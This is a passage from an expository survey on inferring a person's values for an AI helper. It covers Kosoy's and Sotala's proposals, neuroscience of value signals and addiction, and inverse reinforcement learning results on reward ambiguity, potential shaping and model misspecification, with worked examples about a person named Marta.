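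The definition is also unfinished. It originally ranked outcomes without specifying how much better one was than another, so it couldn't be used to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. When a reader pointed this out, Ku agreed to make the definition rank gambles as well. About 42 per cent of the procedures in the code had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

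### Finding the goal a person is best at achieving

Kosoy starts from the idea that an agent is something unusually good at achieving some goal. To find a person's goal, her method considers every possible utility function and asks how well the person does at it compared with a randomly chosen policy. In an earlier version, which she presented in a talk, the measure was

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

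Here π is the person's policy and π′ is a random one. If one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well as Marta by the standard U, then g(U) is 10 bits. A complicated U can fit almost anything, so Kosoy subtracts its Kolmogorov complexity, K(U), measured in bits. The probability that U is the person's utility function is then proportional to

2^(g(U) − K(U))

Random policies are not all equally likely here. Those with short programs are more likely, and a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose Marta's policy is that complicated, and that 300 bits are enough to describe a goal she pursues fairly well, such as good food and time with friends. With some invented figures for how well she does, the formula compares four accounts of her like this:

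| What Marta wants | g(U) | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food and time with friends | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| To do exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| The opposite of good food and friends | About 0 | About 300 | About −300 |

The sensible account scores about 2⁴⁰⁰ times higher. Simplicity alone couldn't produce this result. The formula also gives higher scores to explanations on which Marta is competent. If her goal were to avoid good food and friends, she would be incompetent, because nearly every other policy would achieve it better than hers.

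The result depends on Marta being competent enough. If she were so disorganised that g for the sensible account was only 250, its score would be −50, and the account on which she wants exactly what she does would score higher. The result also depends on how the random policies are drawn. If every sequence of actions were equally likely, the account on which she wants exactly what she does would gain a full bit for each yes-or-no choice she made, with no increase in K(U). Over a long enough life, it would score higher than any account on which she sometimes made mistakes.

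*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which describes Kosoy's wider research programme, extends the measure to account for the person's beliefs. She argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that one can assign a utility function from behaviour alone. Her full proposal still involves the brain, because it would obtain the policy by working out which programs the physical world is running, including the one in Marta's head. The policy would therefore cover situations that never arise. Kosoy also speculates that the method would treat part of Marta's mental life as inputs and outputs, so "behaviour" would include some of her thinking. The machine would serve the goals Marta had before it began to influence her, which removes its incentive to change them.

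Kosoy conjectured that the method would find a nearly unique utility function for an ideal agent. In a reply to a reader, she accepted that the conjecture was false as stated. For any action the agent never chooses, one can change the utility function so that everything after that action is worth zero, and the agent's behaviour is still optimal. If Marta never goes to sea, for instance, two utility functions could assign the same values to her life on land but different values to every voyage. A machine deciding whether to book her a cruise would need the right one. Kosoy has suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

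The inference of a person's goal becomes exact only as the person approaches perfect competence, but a perfectly competent person wouldn't need the machine's help. With a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the machine gained by pursuing it more skilfully than the person could. Kosoy hopes to overcome this by giving the machine more computing power than the person, but hasn't yet proved that it would work.

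The penalty for complexity might also remove something important. Suppose Marta's ordinary behaviour serves two goals equally well, the first being to have pleasant sensations and the second to have them in a life she has chosen and understands. If the second goal takes 20 more bits to describe, the formula makes it about a million times less likely than the first. A powerful machine could then satisfy the first goal in ways she would hate.

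### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala's definition comes from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what an agent receives in a state, while the value of a state also includes the rewards that are likely to follow it. If s′ is the state that follows s,

V(s) = r(s) + γ V(s′)

where r(s) is the reward in s. This equation explains how feelings spread from one situation to another. Sotala describes someone with a fear of snakes who turns down trips to the zoo, and later becomes anxious about any occasion on which someone might invite her. If meeting a snake is worth −10 and γ is 0.9, a zoo visit that leads to snakes is worth −9, and an evening with a friend who will suggest the zoo is worth −8.1, although neither is unpleasant in itself.

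Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain stores the value of these concepts at least partly as *affect*, the good or bad feeling that comes with a thought. For example, Marta may have learned to love big family breakfasts because of the food. If she still cares about them when the food is poor, they have become a value in their own right rather than only a means to something else.

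The proposal requires a feeling that changes with circumstances, and some evidence suggests that affect changes this way. Someone walking alone at night may begin to see familiar streets as dangerous and suddenly find a pleasant short cut unappealing.

A machine using Sotala's definition would first find out what Marta's brain treats as rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. It could predict how rewarding she would find life under an unfamiliar outcome, and how she would then come to feel about it. The machine would apply the same test to its own actions, so it wouldn't rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would disapprove of that.

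This map could contain contradictions, and Sotala expects that the order in which Marta thinks about them may affect which values she ends up with. He suggests that the machine could guide her towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her present values allow it. This gives the machine a lot of influence over what she comes to want, and the protection against misuse depends on how accurate its map is. Sotala acknowledges that the theory is too general to make new predictions and that he had not examined the neuroscience in depth.

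### How well brain signals predict choices

Neuroscientists have found signals that resemble the ones Sotala needs. Many are in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded 931 neurons in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose. The researchers inferred these values from the monkeys' choices. A monkey equally willing to take one drop of one juice or three drops of another values the first three times as highly per drop.

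Human brain scans show a similar pattern. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The Valuation System*, combined 206 scanning studies and found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region, rises with how much people value something. These signals also seem to affect choices. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices*, biased monkeys' decisions by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex.

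Predicting a particular choice is harder. In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) scanned 26 people while they looked at products and prices and decided whether to buy. Brain activity before the decision predicted the purchase about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and added only a little to what the participants' own ratings predicted. Scanners measure blood flow across large numbers of neurons, so better instruments might predict choices much more accurately.

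Even a signal that predicted every choice might not separate values from mistakes. Researchers usually identify a value signal by how well it matches choices, so if someone habitually chose the wrong dessert, the signal could match her habit. Researchers can also check the signal against the feelings people report at the time, but those can be influenced too. In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) gave 20 people the same wines at different stated prices. The participants reported enjoying a wine more when they thought it was expensive, and activity in their medial orbitofrontal cortex was higher. The extra enjoyment may have been real, but the signal doesn't show whether a helper should buy them expensive wine or put a false price on cheap wine.

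### When wanting and liking disagree

Addiction shows why a machine might need to choose between signals. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of receiving it. They measure liking in rats by watching their faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food, but still lick their lips normally when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction as an increase in wanting. Repeated drug use makes the brain respond more strongly to anything associated with the drug, even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before.

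Suppose Marta is addicted to a drug that she intensely wants but hardly likes. A machine that treated what she wants as what she values would get her more of it. Sotala would have the machine go by what she likes instead, because he thinks a desire without any liking is closer to a compulsion than to something a person cares about. He offers this as an intuition that needs further investigation.

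Liking can also mislead. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but when their bodies run short of salt, they begin to want it before tasting it again and finding that they now like it. A helper that relied only on what the rats had liked before would withhold the salt they needed.

A third possibility, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1971, is that an addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. Sotala's theory can represent this partly as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user, but he says it doesn't fully explain why people act against such feelings. Ku's method would look for Marta's higher-order standards and give the craving less weight if it conflicted with them. The method could give a different answer for an addict who was content with her craving, even if her wanting and liking signals were the same as Marta's.

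Kosoy's method might have more trouble if Marta is very good at obtaining the drug and very bad at giving it up, because she is then much better at achieving the goal that she may regret. Kosoy acknowledges that her framework might need to treat a person as several agents, or as someone whose goals change over time, though she would rather start with a single agent and see whether that fails. Choosing whether wanting or liking should guide a helper requires a view about what matters in a life.

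### Who labels the parts?

Armstrong makes a general version of this objection. He thinks a person's preferences are an interpretation of her brain, and that physical facts alone don't single out one interpretation. A complete recording might show that one group of neurons becomes active before Marta reaches for cake. Someone would still have to decide whether to interpret that activity as a desire for cake, a belief that cake is healthy, or the start of a habit.

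A thermostat illustrates the difficulty. When the room gets warm, a strip of metal bends and closes a switch. If the switch controls an air conditioner, the thermostat seems to be keeping the room cool. If it controls a heater, the same strip makes a hot room hotter. Nobody could tell which device the switch controls by studying the strip alone. Ku replies that a brain differs from a thermostat because it reasons about what causes its sensations. If crediting Marta with thoughts about the outside world explains her brain better than crediting her only with thoughts about sensations, then her thoughts are about the world. That may settle what a thought refers to, but the program must still decide whether the thought is a belief or a preference.

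Armstrong agrees that access to the brain makes the task easier. Researchers could identify one region as a centre of pleasure and another as involved in memory. The machine might then need far fewer labels than if it learned from behaviour alone, though people would still have to supply some of them.

Those labels only need to work for humans. Because people share much of their anatomy and evolutionary history, a rule fitted to human brains could be right about Marta even if it were useless for an octopus. Researchers might begin with actions that almost everyone would call mistakes, such as pulling at a door marked "push". If the same kind of brain activity accompanied mistakes in thousands of clear cases, a machine could look for that activity in Marta's less obvious cases.

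This is a good reply to the claim that the labels can't be found at all. People already apply them to each other, and nobody has shown that the rule they use is too complicated to learn. The reply is weaker for addiction and for questions about how to live, where people disagree about which acts are mistakes. The brain activity that accompanies a wrong guess about a door might be absent when someone wastes ten years on an ambition she later regrets.

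### A chip with no hidden parts

A complete record of the brain would help only if researchers could work out what its parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods on a simulation of a much simpler system, the MOS 6502 chip found in early home computers and game consoles. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected and could record the state of every one at every moment. For "behaviour", they had the chip run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

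In one test they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study what happens after damage to part of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors perform basic operations that aren't specific to any game, but an investigator who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip contained a set of *Donkey Kong* transistors. Similarly, if damage to part of Marta's brain stopped her choosing cake, this wouldn't show that her love of cake was stored there.

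Other methods had similar results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no special role in producing brightness. Statistical summaries of the whole chip picked up real features, such as its clock signal, but didn't reveal how it processes information. Jonas and Kording could recognise these failures because engineers already understood the chip.

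The experiment is strong evidence that complete data isn't enough when the methods of analysis are poor. It is weaker evidence against reading values from a brain, because brains are built differently from chips. Neurons with related functions often sit together, and many brain regions continue to work after losing a few cells, so the same methods may be more informative in a brain. Researchers can also ask a person what she was thinking. To find values, Ku and Kosoy would search for a description of the whole system rather than disable parts one at a time. With unlimited computing power, such a search might find the chip's real organisation. Jonas and Kording didn't test that kind of search, and nobody has yet shown that a version practical on real computers would work on even a small brain.

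## How much can be recovered when the person's way of deciding is known

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds because a machine without a known account of how Marta decides can explain anything she does by changing that account. But even if the machine is given the correct account, such as that she always takes the best action or that she is noisily rational with a particular β, many reward functions can still fit her behavior, however long it observes her. How much this matters depends on how the machine uses the reward function it infers.

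Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions survive in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for a person who never makes a mistake. Let R list the reward in each state, P_π the probabilities of moving between states under her policy, and P_a the probabilities if she took action a instead. Her policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

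Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, her action leads to at least as much expected reward as any alternative would. A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes all actions equally good.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way we write rewards down. Behaviour never changes if we add the same amount to every state's reward, or if we multiply every reward by the same positive number, as when counting in cents instead of dollars. They also count the all-zero reward function as representational ambiguity, because no experiment can rule it out. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when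 two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some setting, but not in the one the machine observed.

Their example of the second kind is a maze in which someone always takes a shortest path to square x. She may care only about x, or she may also like square y, though less, and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can show which is true. If she goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, then y must be worth something to her, and the distances show roughly how much.

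### Two rooms and a bonus that cancels

One form of ambiguity is especially hard to see in behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what a designer can add to a reward function without changing the best policy. The answer is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

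R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose each state is assigned a number, called its potential, and the rewards are changed so that a person gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Over a lifetime these added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect, so the best policy stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the rewards apart from rescaling may alter the best policy.

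Suppose Marta's house has two rooms, A and B, each with a left and a right door, and γ is 0.9. The only thing she enjoys is staying in B, which is worth 1 per step. Now add a potential of 0 for A and 10 for B:

| Room and door | Leads to | True reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | B | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| A, right | A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B, right | B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
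| B, left | A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The true account is that Marta likes being in B, while the other is that she loves walking through A's left door and hates leaving B. On both accounts, she should leave A by the left door and then stay in B, which is worth 9 starting from A.

Then a builder swaps the doors in A, so that the left one leads back to A and the right one to B. A machine that has learned the second reward function will send Marta through the left door forever, predicting 9 each time. She will get nothing. The best policy would have been worth 9 to her, so her regret is 9.

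This is consistent with the 1999 result, which holds in every environment, because the machine recorded the bonus differently. Shaping adds a bonus of 9 for moving from A to B, whichever door she uses, but the machine tied the bonus to the left door. If it had recorded the bonus as shaping defines it, it would have moved the bonus from the left door to the right one after the swap. Before the swap, the left door always led to B, so no observation could show which version was correct.

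Storing rewards by where an action leads doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for something that cannot happen. The machine never saw the left door lead from A back to A, so its reward function could assign any reward to that event, and after the swap the event happens every time Marta uses the door. They prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, a reward function that fits all the old evidence can give that action any expected reward. This result requires that rewards can vary with the next state. If they can't, shaping alone still causes the failure in the table.

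### What a noisy person gives away

A machine can learn more from someone who makes mistakes, provided it knows how she makes them. If Marta never errs, the machine sees only that she prefers the left door in A. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, it also sees how often she takes it. Going left is worth 9 to her and going right is worth 8.1, because she would go left on the next step, so she chooses left about 71 per cent of the time. If staying in B were worth 2 instead of 1, the gap would double to 1.8 and she would choose left about 86 per cent of the time. The machine can therefore learn the scale of her rewards. But the shaped rewards in the table produce the same gaps as the true ones, so she would choose left about 71 per cent of the time under either.

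Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact description of what is left. They consider a close relative of noisy rationality, in which a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. A number λ, which plays the part of 1/β, sets the size of the bonus. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of each action and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that it leads to s′. Then, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function explains the behaviour and makes v(s) the value of being in s:

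f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states. The observer can measure everything on the right except v, and the behaviour gives no information about v. Changing v changes the rewards by potential shaping, so shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, n fewer than needed. In Marta's house there are four rewards and two independent observed probabilities, and the two missing numbers are the values of being in A and in B.

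*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to other smooth forms of noise. The analysis doesn't extend to a person who always takes the best action, or who usually does and otherwise picks at random, because such a person's choices don't show how much better the best action is than the others.

Another response is to accept the ambiguity and pick one reward function by a fixed rule. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule and proves how closely one can estimate the chosen function from limited data. The rule gives the estimate a definite target, though Marta's own reward function may be a different member of the same family.

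### Second environments, impatience and deadlines

When Marta chooses a door, she responds both to the door itself and to what lies behind it. A second environment, in which both of A's doors lead back to A, can separate the two. Her future is then the same whichever door she takes, so any preference between them must be for the doors themselves. With β = 1, she will use each door half the time under her true rewards, whereas under the shaped rewards she would use the left one more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

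Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If a machine observes the same reward function at work under two different sets of transition probabilities or two different discount factors, it can recover the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two settings differ in the right way. They call such a pair *value-distinguishing*. Writing the second setting with a tilde, the requirement is that

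w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is the same in every state. In other words, apart from constants, no shaping that goes unnoticed in the first setting also goes unnoticed in the second. Swapping the doors in A meets this requirement, and so does leaving the house alone and changing γ from 0.9 to any other value.

Changing a real person's patience is difficult. The machine could observe someone less patient than Marta, but it would have to know that they wanted the same things. A deadline may be more practical. Suppose Marta has to leave the house at noon, and it makes no difference to her which room she leaves from. Her last choice before noon depends only on her immediate rewards, so the machine can infer those and work backwards. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward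 doesn't change over time, the machine knows what the end is worth to her, and her actions can lead to enough different histories. In the two-room house, a deadline two steps away is enough, though the machine would have to see her face it many times.

All of this assumes that the machine has Marta's exact choice probabilities. If the two environments are nearly alike, their equations are nearly redundant, and a small error in an observed frequency can become a large error in the inferred reward. An observer with limited time should therefore look for a large change in Marta's circumstances, although such a change may also alter what she wants.

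### Which ambiguities do harm

An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if it can't change the result. To apply this test, Skalse and colleagues work out what several sources of evidence leave open, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person:

| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of someone who never errs | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisily rational person takes each action | Potential shaping, and changes that average out over the possible results of an action |
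| Noisy comparisons of episodes of any length | Only the rewards for things that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories from the start | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for things that can't be reached |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole histories | The same, and the scale |
| Error-free rankings of episodes | The scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order of the rewards |

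Nearly all of these sources are sufficient if the machine only has to find a best policy for the environment it learned in. The shaped rewards would serve Marta well as long as her doors stayed the same, but a psychologist could not use them to learn why she goes to B.

The exception is the last row, where chance is involved. Suppose toast is worth 1 to Marta, porridge 2 and pancakes 6, and the machine has learned only that she prefers pancakes to porridge and porridge to toast. The eggs are old, so there is an even chance that the pancakes will fail and leave her with toast. Trying them is worth 3.5 on average, which beats porridge. If porridge were worth 5, her ranking would be the same, but porridge would be the better choice.

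Noisy comparisons can reveal how strongly Marta prefers one option to another, because she makes more mistakes when the gap in value is small. With β = 1, she would choose pancakes over porridge 98 per cent of the time if the gap were 4, and 73 per cent of the time if it were 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each comparison often enough to measure how frequently she chooses each option. With many other kinds of noise, those frequencies would not show the size of the gap.

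What the machine can learn also depends on what Marta compares. If she always starts in A, comparisons of single steps can distinguish the two reward functions in the table, but comparisons of whole histories can't, because the shaping terms cancel by the end. Suppose she sees one clip of herself going left from A and another of herself going right. She would have no preference if she judged each clip by its true reward, but a strong one if she had the shaped rewards. A real Marta might well prefer the first clip because she knows that going left leads to B, in which case the machine would have the wrong model of her judgements.

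Combining two sources of evidence about a person's values helps when each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues prove this, but they also find that most sources leave similar possibilities open as long as the environment stays the same. They suggest gathering evidence from several environments instead.

### Letting the machine choose the tests

Interaction with a person doesn't by itself supply that variety. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about the original assistance game, which keeps the person and the robot in one environment. The ambiguity matters little if the robot will only work there, but it becomes a problem when Marta moves house and takes the robot with her.

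A machine that can choose its tests can do much better. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who has complete control over what each action leads to, and a person who never errs. The experimenter finds the person's best and worst states by having her choose between states in a knockout tournament. For every other state, the person then chooses between getting it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst.

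In the breakfast example, Marta's best option is pancakes, worth 6, and her worst is toast, worth 1. The machine offers her a choice between porridge and a gamble that gives a 50 per cent chance of pancakes and otherwise toast. The gamble is worth 3.5, so she takes it. She also takes it when the chance of pancakes is 25 per cent and the gamble is worth 2.25, but at 12.5 per cent it is worth only about 1.6 and she chooses the porridge. Each answer halves the range in which the value of porridge could lie. On a scale from 0 for toast to 1 for pancakes, ten choices locate porridge to within about 0.001 of its true value, 0.2. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy required.

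Nobody has this much control over a person's life, and few people would accept a real gamble between their best and worst possible futures. Someone with an emulation of Marta could come closer to that control by restarting it in different simulated houses, although the emulation might also object.

Amin and Singh also studied a weaker experimenter, who can only move the walls of a maze. In their simulations, one of the 100 squares was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried inferring these rewards from a single maze, using 100 different mazes and various rules for picking a reward function, but even the best attempt misjudged some square by more than 5. They did better by choosing each new maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that when the mazes come from a fixed set, this method needs only slightly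 more experiments than the best possible strategy.

### When the machine changes the incentives

Sometimes the person is responding partly to the machine itself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. The leader has to learn the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good strategy. The main example is a team of rangers trying to predict a poacher.

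Suppose the rangers spend half their time in the north of a park and half in the south. One poacher doesn't care about rangers, and values a trip to either area at 1. Another values a trip at 3 if the rangers are elsewhere and at −1 if they are there, which also averages 1. Both will divide their time equally between the two areas, so the rangers can't learn which one they face, however long they watch. If the rangers move permanently to the north, the first poacher carries on as before, while the second, with β = 1, goes south 98 per cent of the time. Rangers who mainly want to protect the north therefore need to know which poacher they face, because moving there deters only the second.

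Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single fixed strategy produces enough information, however long the leader observes. Their method instead picks a new strategy for the leader each round, choosing the one that should draw the most informative response. The leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. In simulated anti-poaching patrols, the method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing expert strategies.

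The guarantee requires an opening phase of exploration, as when a household assistant cooks both porridge and toast to see which Marta takes. The length of this phase grows exponentially with how reliably the follower chooses and how large the rewards can be, though the method can run without it. The leader must also know how noisy the follower's choices are and which features of a situation could matter to him. The theory covers games with a single decision per round, and extending it to longer sequences of decisions is still an open problem.

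Other people change Marta's incentives too. She may make pancakes when her friend Sam visits because she likes them, or because Sam does. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each person's reward as her own enjoyment plus a weight λ times the average enjoyment of the others present. λ is positive if she wants to help them and negative if she wants to harm them. Observing one group leaves the same shaping ambiguity as observing one person in one environment, even if the machine knows everyone's λ. But if the machine sees each person in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, it can recover everyone's own enjoyment up to a constant. Adding one person can provide the necessary groups.

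This would be a useful way to separate what Marta wants for herself from what she does for others. But the model assumes that everyone already knows what the others enjoy, and that Marta cares equally about Sam and a stranger.

### Acting well without recovering the reward

A machine can sometimes serve a person well without determining exactly what she values. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an algorithm that may never find an expert's reward function but still performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that function. If every task is the same, the machine can copy what it saw the first time.

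Copying is less reliable when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people alter their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their past behaviour may fail to predict how they will respond to a new policy.

Amin, Jiang and Singh study an intermediate case, in which the machine faces a series of different tasks that it didn't choose. Marta's values stay the same across tasks, and each task adds a known goal, such as parking a car. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, Marta objects and demonstrates what she would have done.

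The algorithm keeps a region of possible values that contains the true ones, and acts as though the centre of the region were correct. Each demonstration after a mistake rules out half of the region, and the machine draws a new region around the rest. If d numbers describe Marta's values, each between −1 and 1, the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

With five numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 270, even if the machine performs a million tasks. Someone who chooses the tasks to be as awkward as possible can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d.

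The machine may never fully identify Marta's values in this way, because the tasks that would reveal the rest of them may never come up. If one does, she will have to correct the machine again. The guarantee limits how many mistakes the machine makes, but it doesn't ensure that Marta can undo them. For example, if the machine paves over her garden before learning how much she values it, her demonstration will come too late to save the garden.

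## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

If a machine has a false idea of how Marta decides, more observation can make it more confident without making it more accurate.

Suppose Marta prefers toast but chooses porridge on 60 mornings out of 100 because the oats are in front of the bread. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality leans towards whichever food she has chosen more often. After five mornings, there is a 32 per cent chance that she has chosen toast more often, which would lead the assistant to the right answer. After 101 mornings, that chance is about 2 per cent, because more data makes a lucky sample less likely without correcting the assistant's wrong assumption about how she chooses.

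The assistant may also have no sign that anything is wrong. If it estimates the size of her preference as well, it will choose the value that best fits her record, a preference for porridge of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 units. This value predicts porridge on exactly 60 mornings out of 100. Someone would have to move the bread to the front to expose the mistake.

### Temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model might predict this behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

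They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

Suppose a doughnut gives Marta 5 units of pleasure when she eats it and 4 units of regret one step later, while a salad gives her nothing at first and 4 units of pleasure one step later. With k = 1, she discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Three steps before lunch, the doughnut is worth 5/4 − 4/5 = 0.45 to her and the salad 4/5 = 0.80, so she plans to have the salad. At the counter, the doughnut is worth 5 − 4/2 = 3 and the salad 4/2 = 2, so she buys the doughnut. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 1 and the salad 4, but an assistant that assumes noisy rationality will infer from her purchase that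 she prefers the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience together. It allows for naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, and for sophisticated people, who foresee it and may take a longer route to avoid a shop. In one test, the program was given data on someone who ate at a doughnut shop twice and once took a detour around a second doughnut shop to eat at a vegetarian café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

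The researchers also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent (±7 points) thought the walker preferred the café. Both figures are close to even, so they are better evidence that the walks are ambiguous than that the walker wanted the café. Other participants saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker. In their explanations, false beliefs (such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open) and simple preferences were more common than temptation. A model that added temptation but left out false beliefs could therefore make new mistakes.

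### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which false assumptions about a person a machine can safely make when it has unlimited data. The answer depends on what the machine needs to learn. If it only needs a best policy for the environment it observed, it can assume the person is noisily rational as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes.

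If the machine has to rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, the only harmless error is a wrong β. That error multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the machine misjudges the strength of the person's preferences but still ranks the policies correctly. If the machine instead assumes that the person never errs, no error in its model of the person is harmless.

Marta's habits fall outside the harmless range, because she takes the oats and the doughnut most often without valuing them most.

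None of the usual assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the world responds to the person's actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5. The paper proves that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward function and the true one, except in environments where actions make no difference. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a small error in the discount factor or the model of the world would lead to a reward function that ranked policies similarly to the true one.

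Potential shaping causes the problem. Suppose Marta can walk straight home or go by the market, and the market route is worth 1 more to her. Potential shaping adds 0.9x to the reward for reaching the market and subtracts x from the reward for the next step, from the market to her home. A machine that assumes γ = 0.9 can't detect the change, because the loss of x comes one step later, counts as 0.9x, and cancels the gain. But if Marta's γ is really 0.91, the two changes sum to 0.9x − 0.91x = −0.01x. With x = 200, the market route loses 2 units and becomes the worse choice. If the error in γ were only 0.001, x would have to be 2,000 to have the same effect. The theorem applies to every error because it puts no limit on x.

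Errors about the environment work in a similar way. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these results, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point on the slippery floor, so they can't be told apart from the person's behaviour there. On a dry floor, where she always goes straight, moving right still earns 1 point under the first function but −1 under the second.

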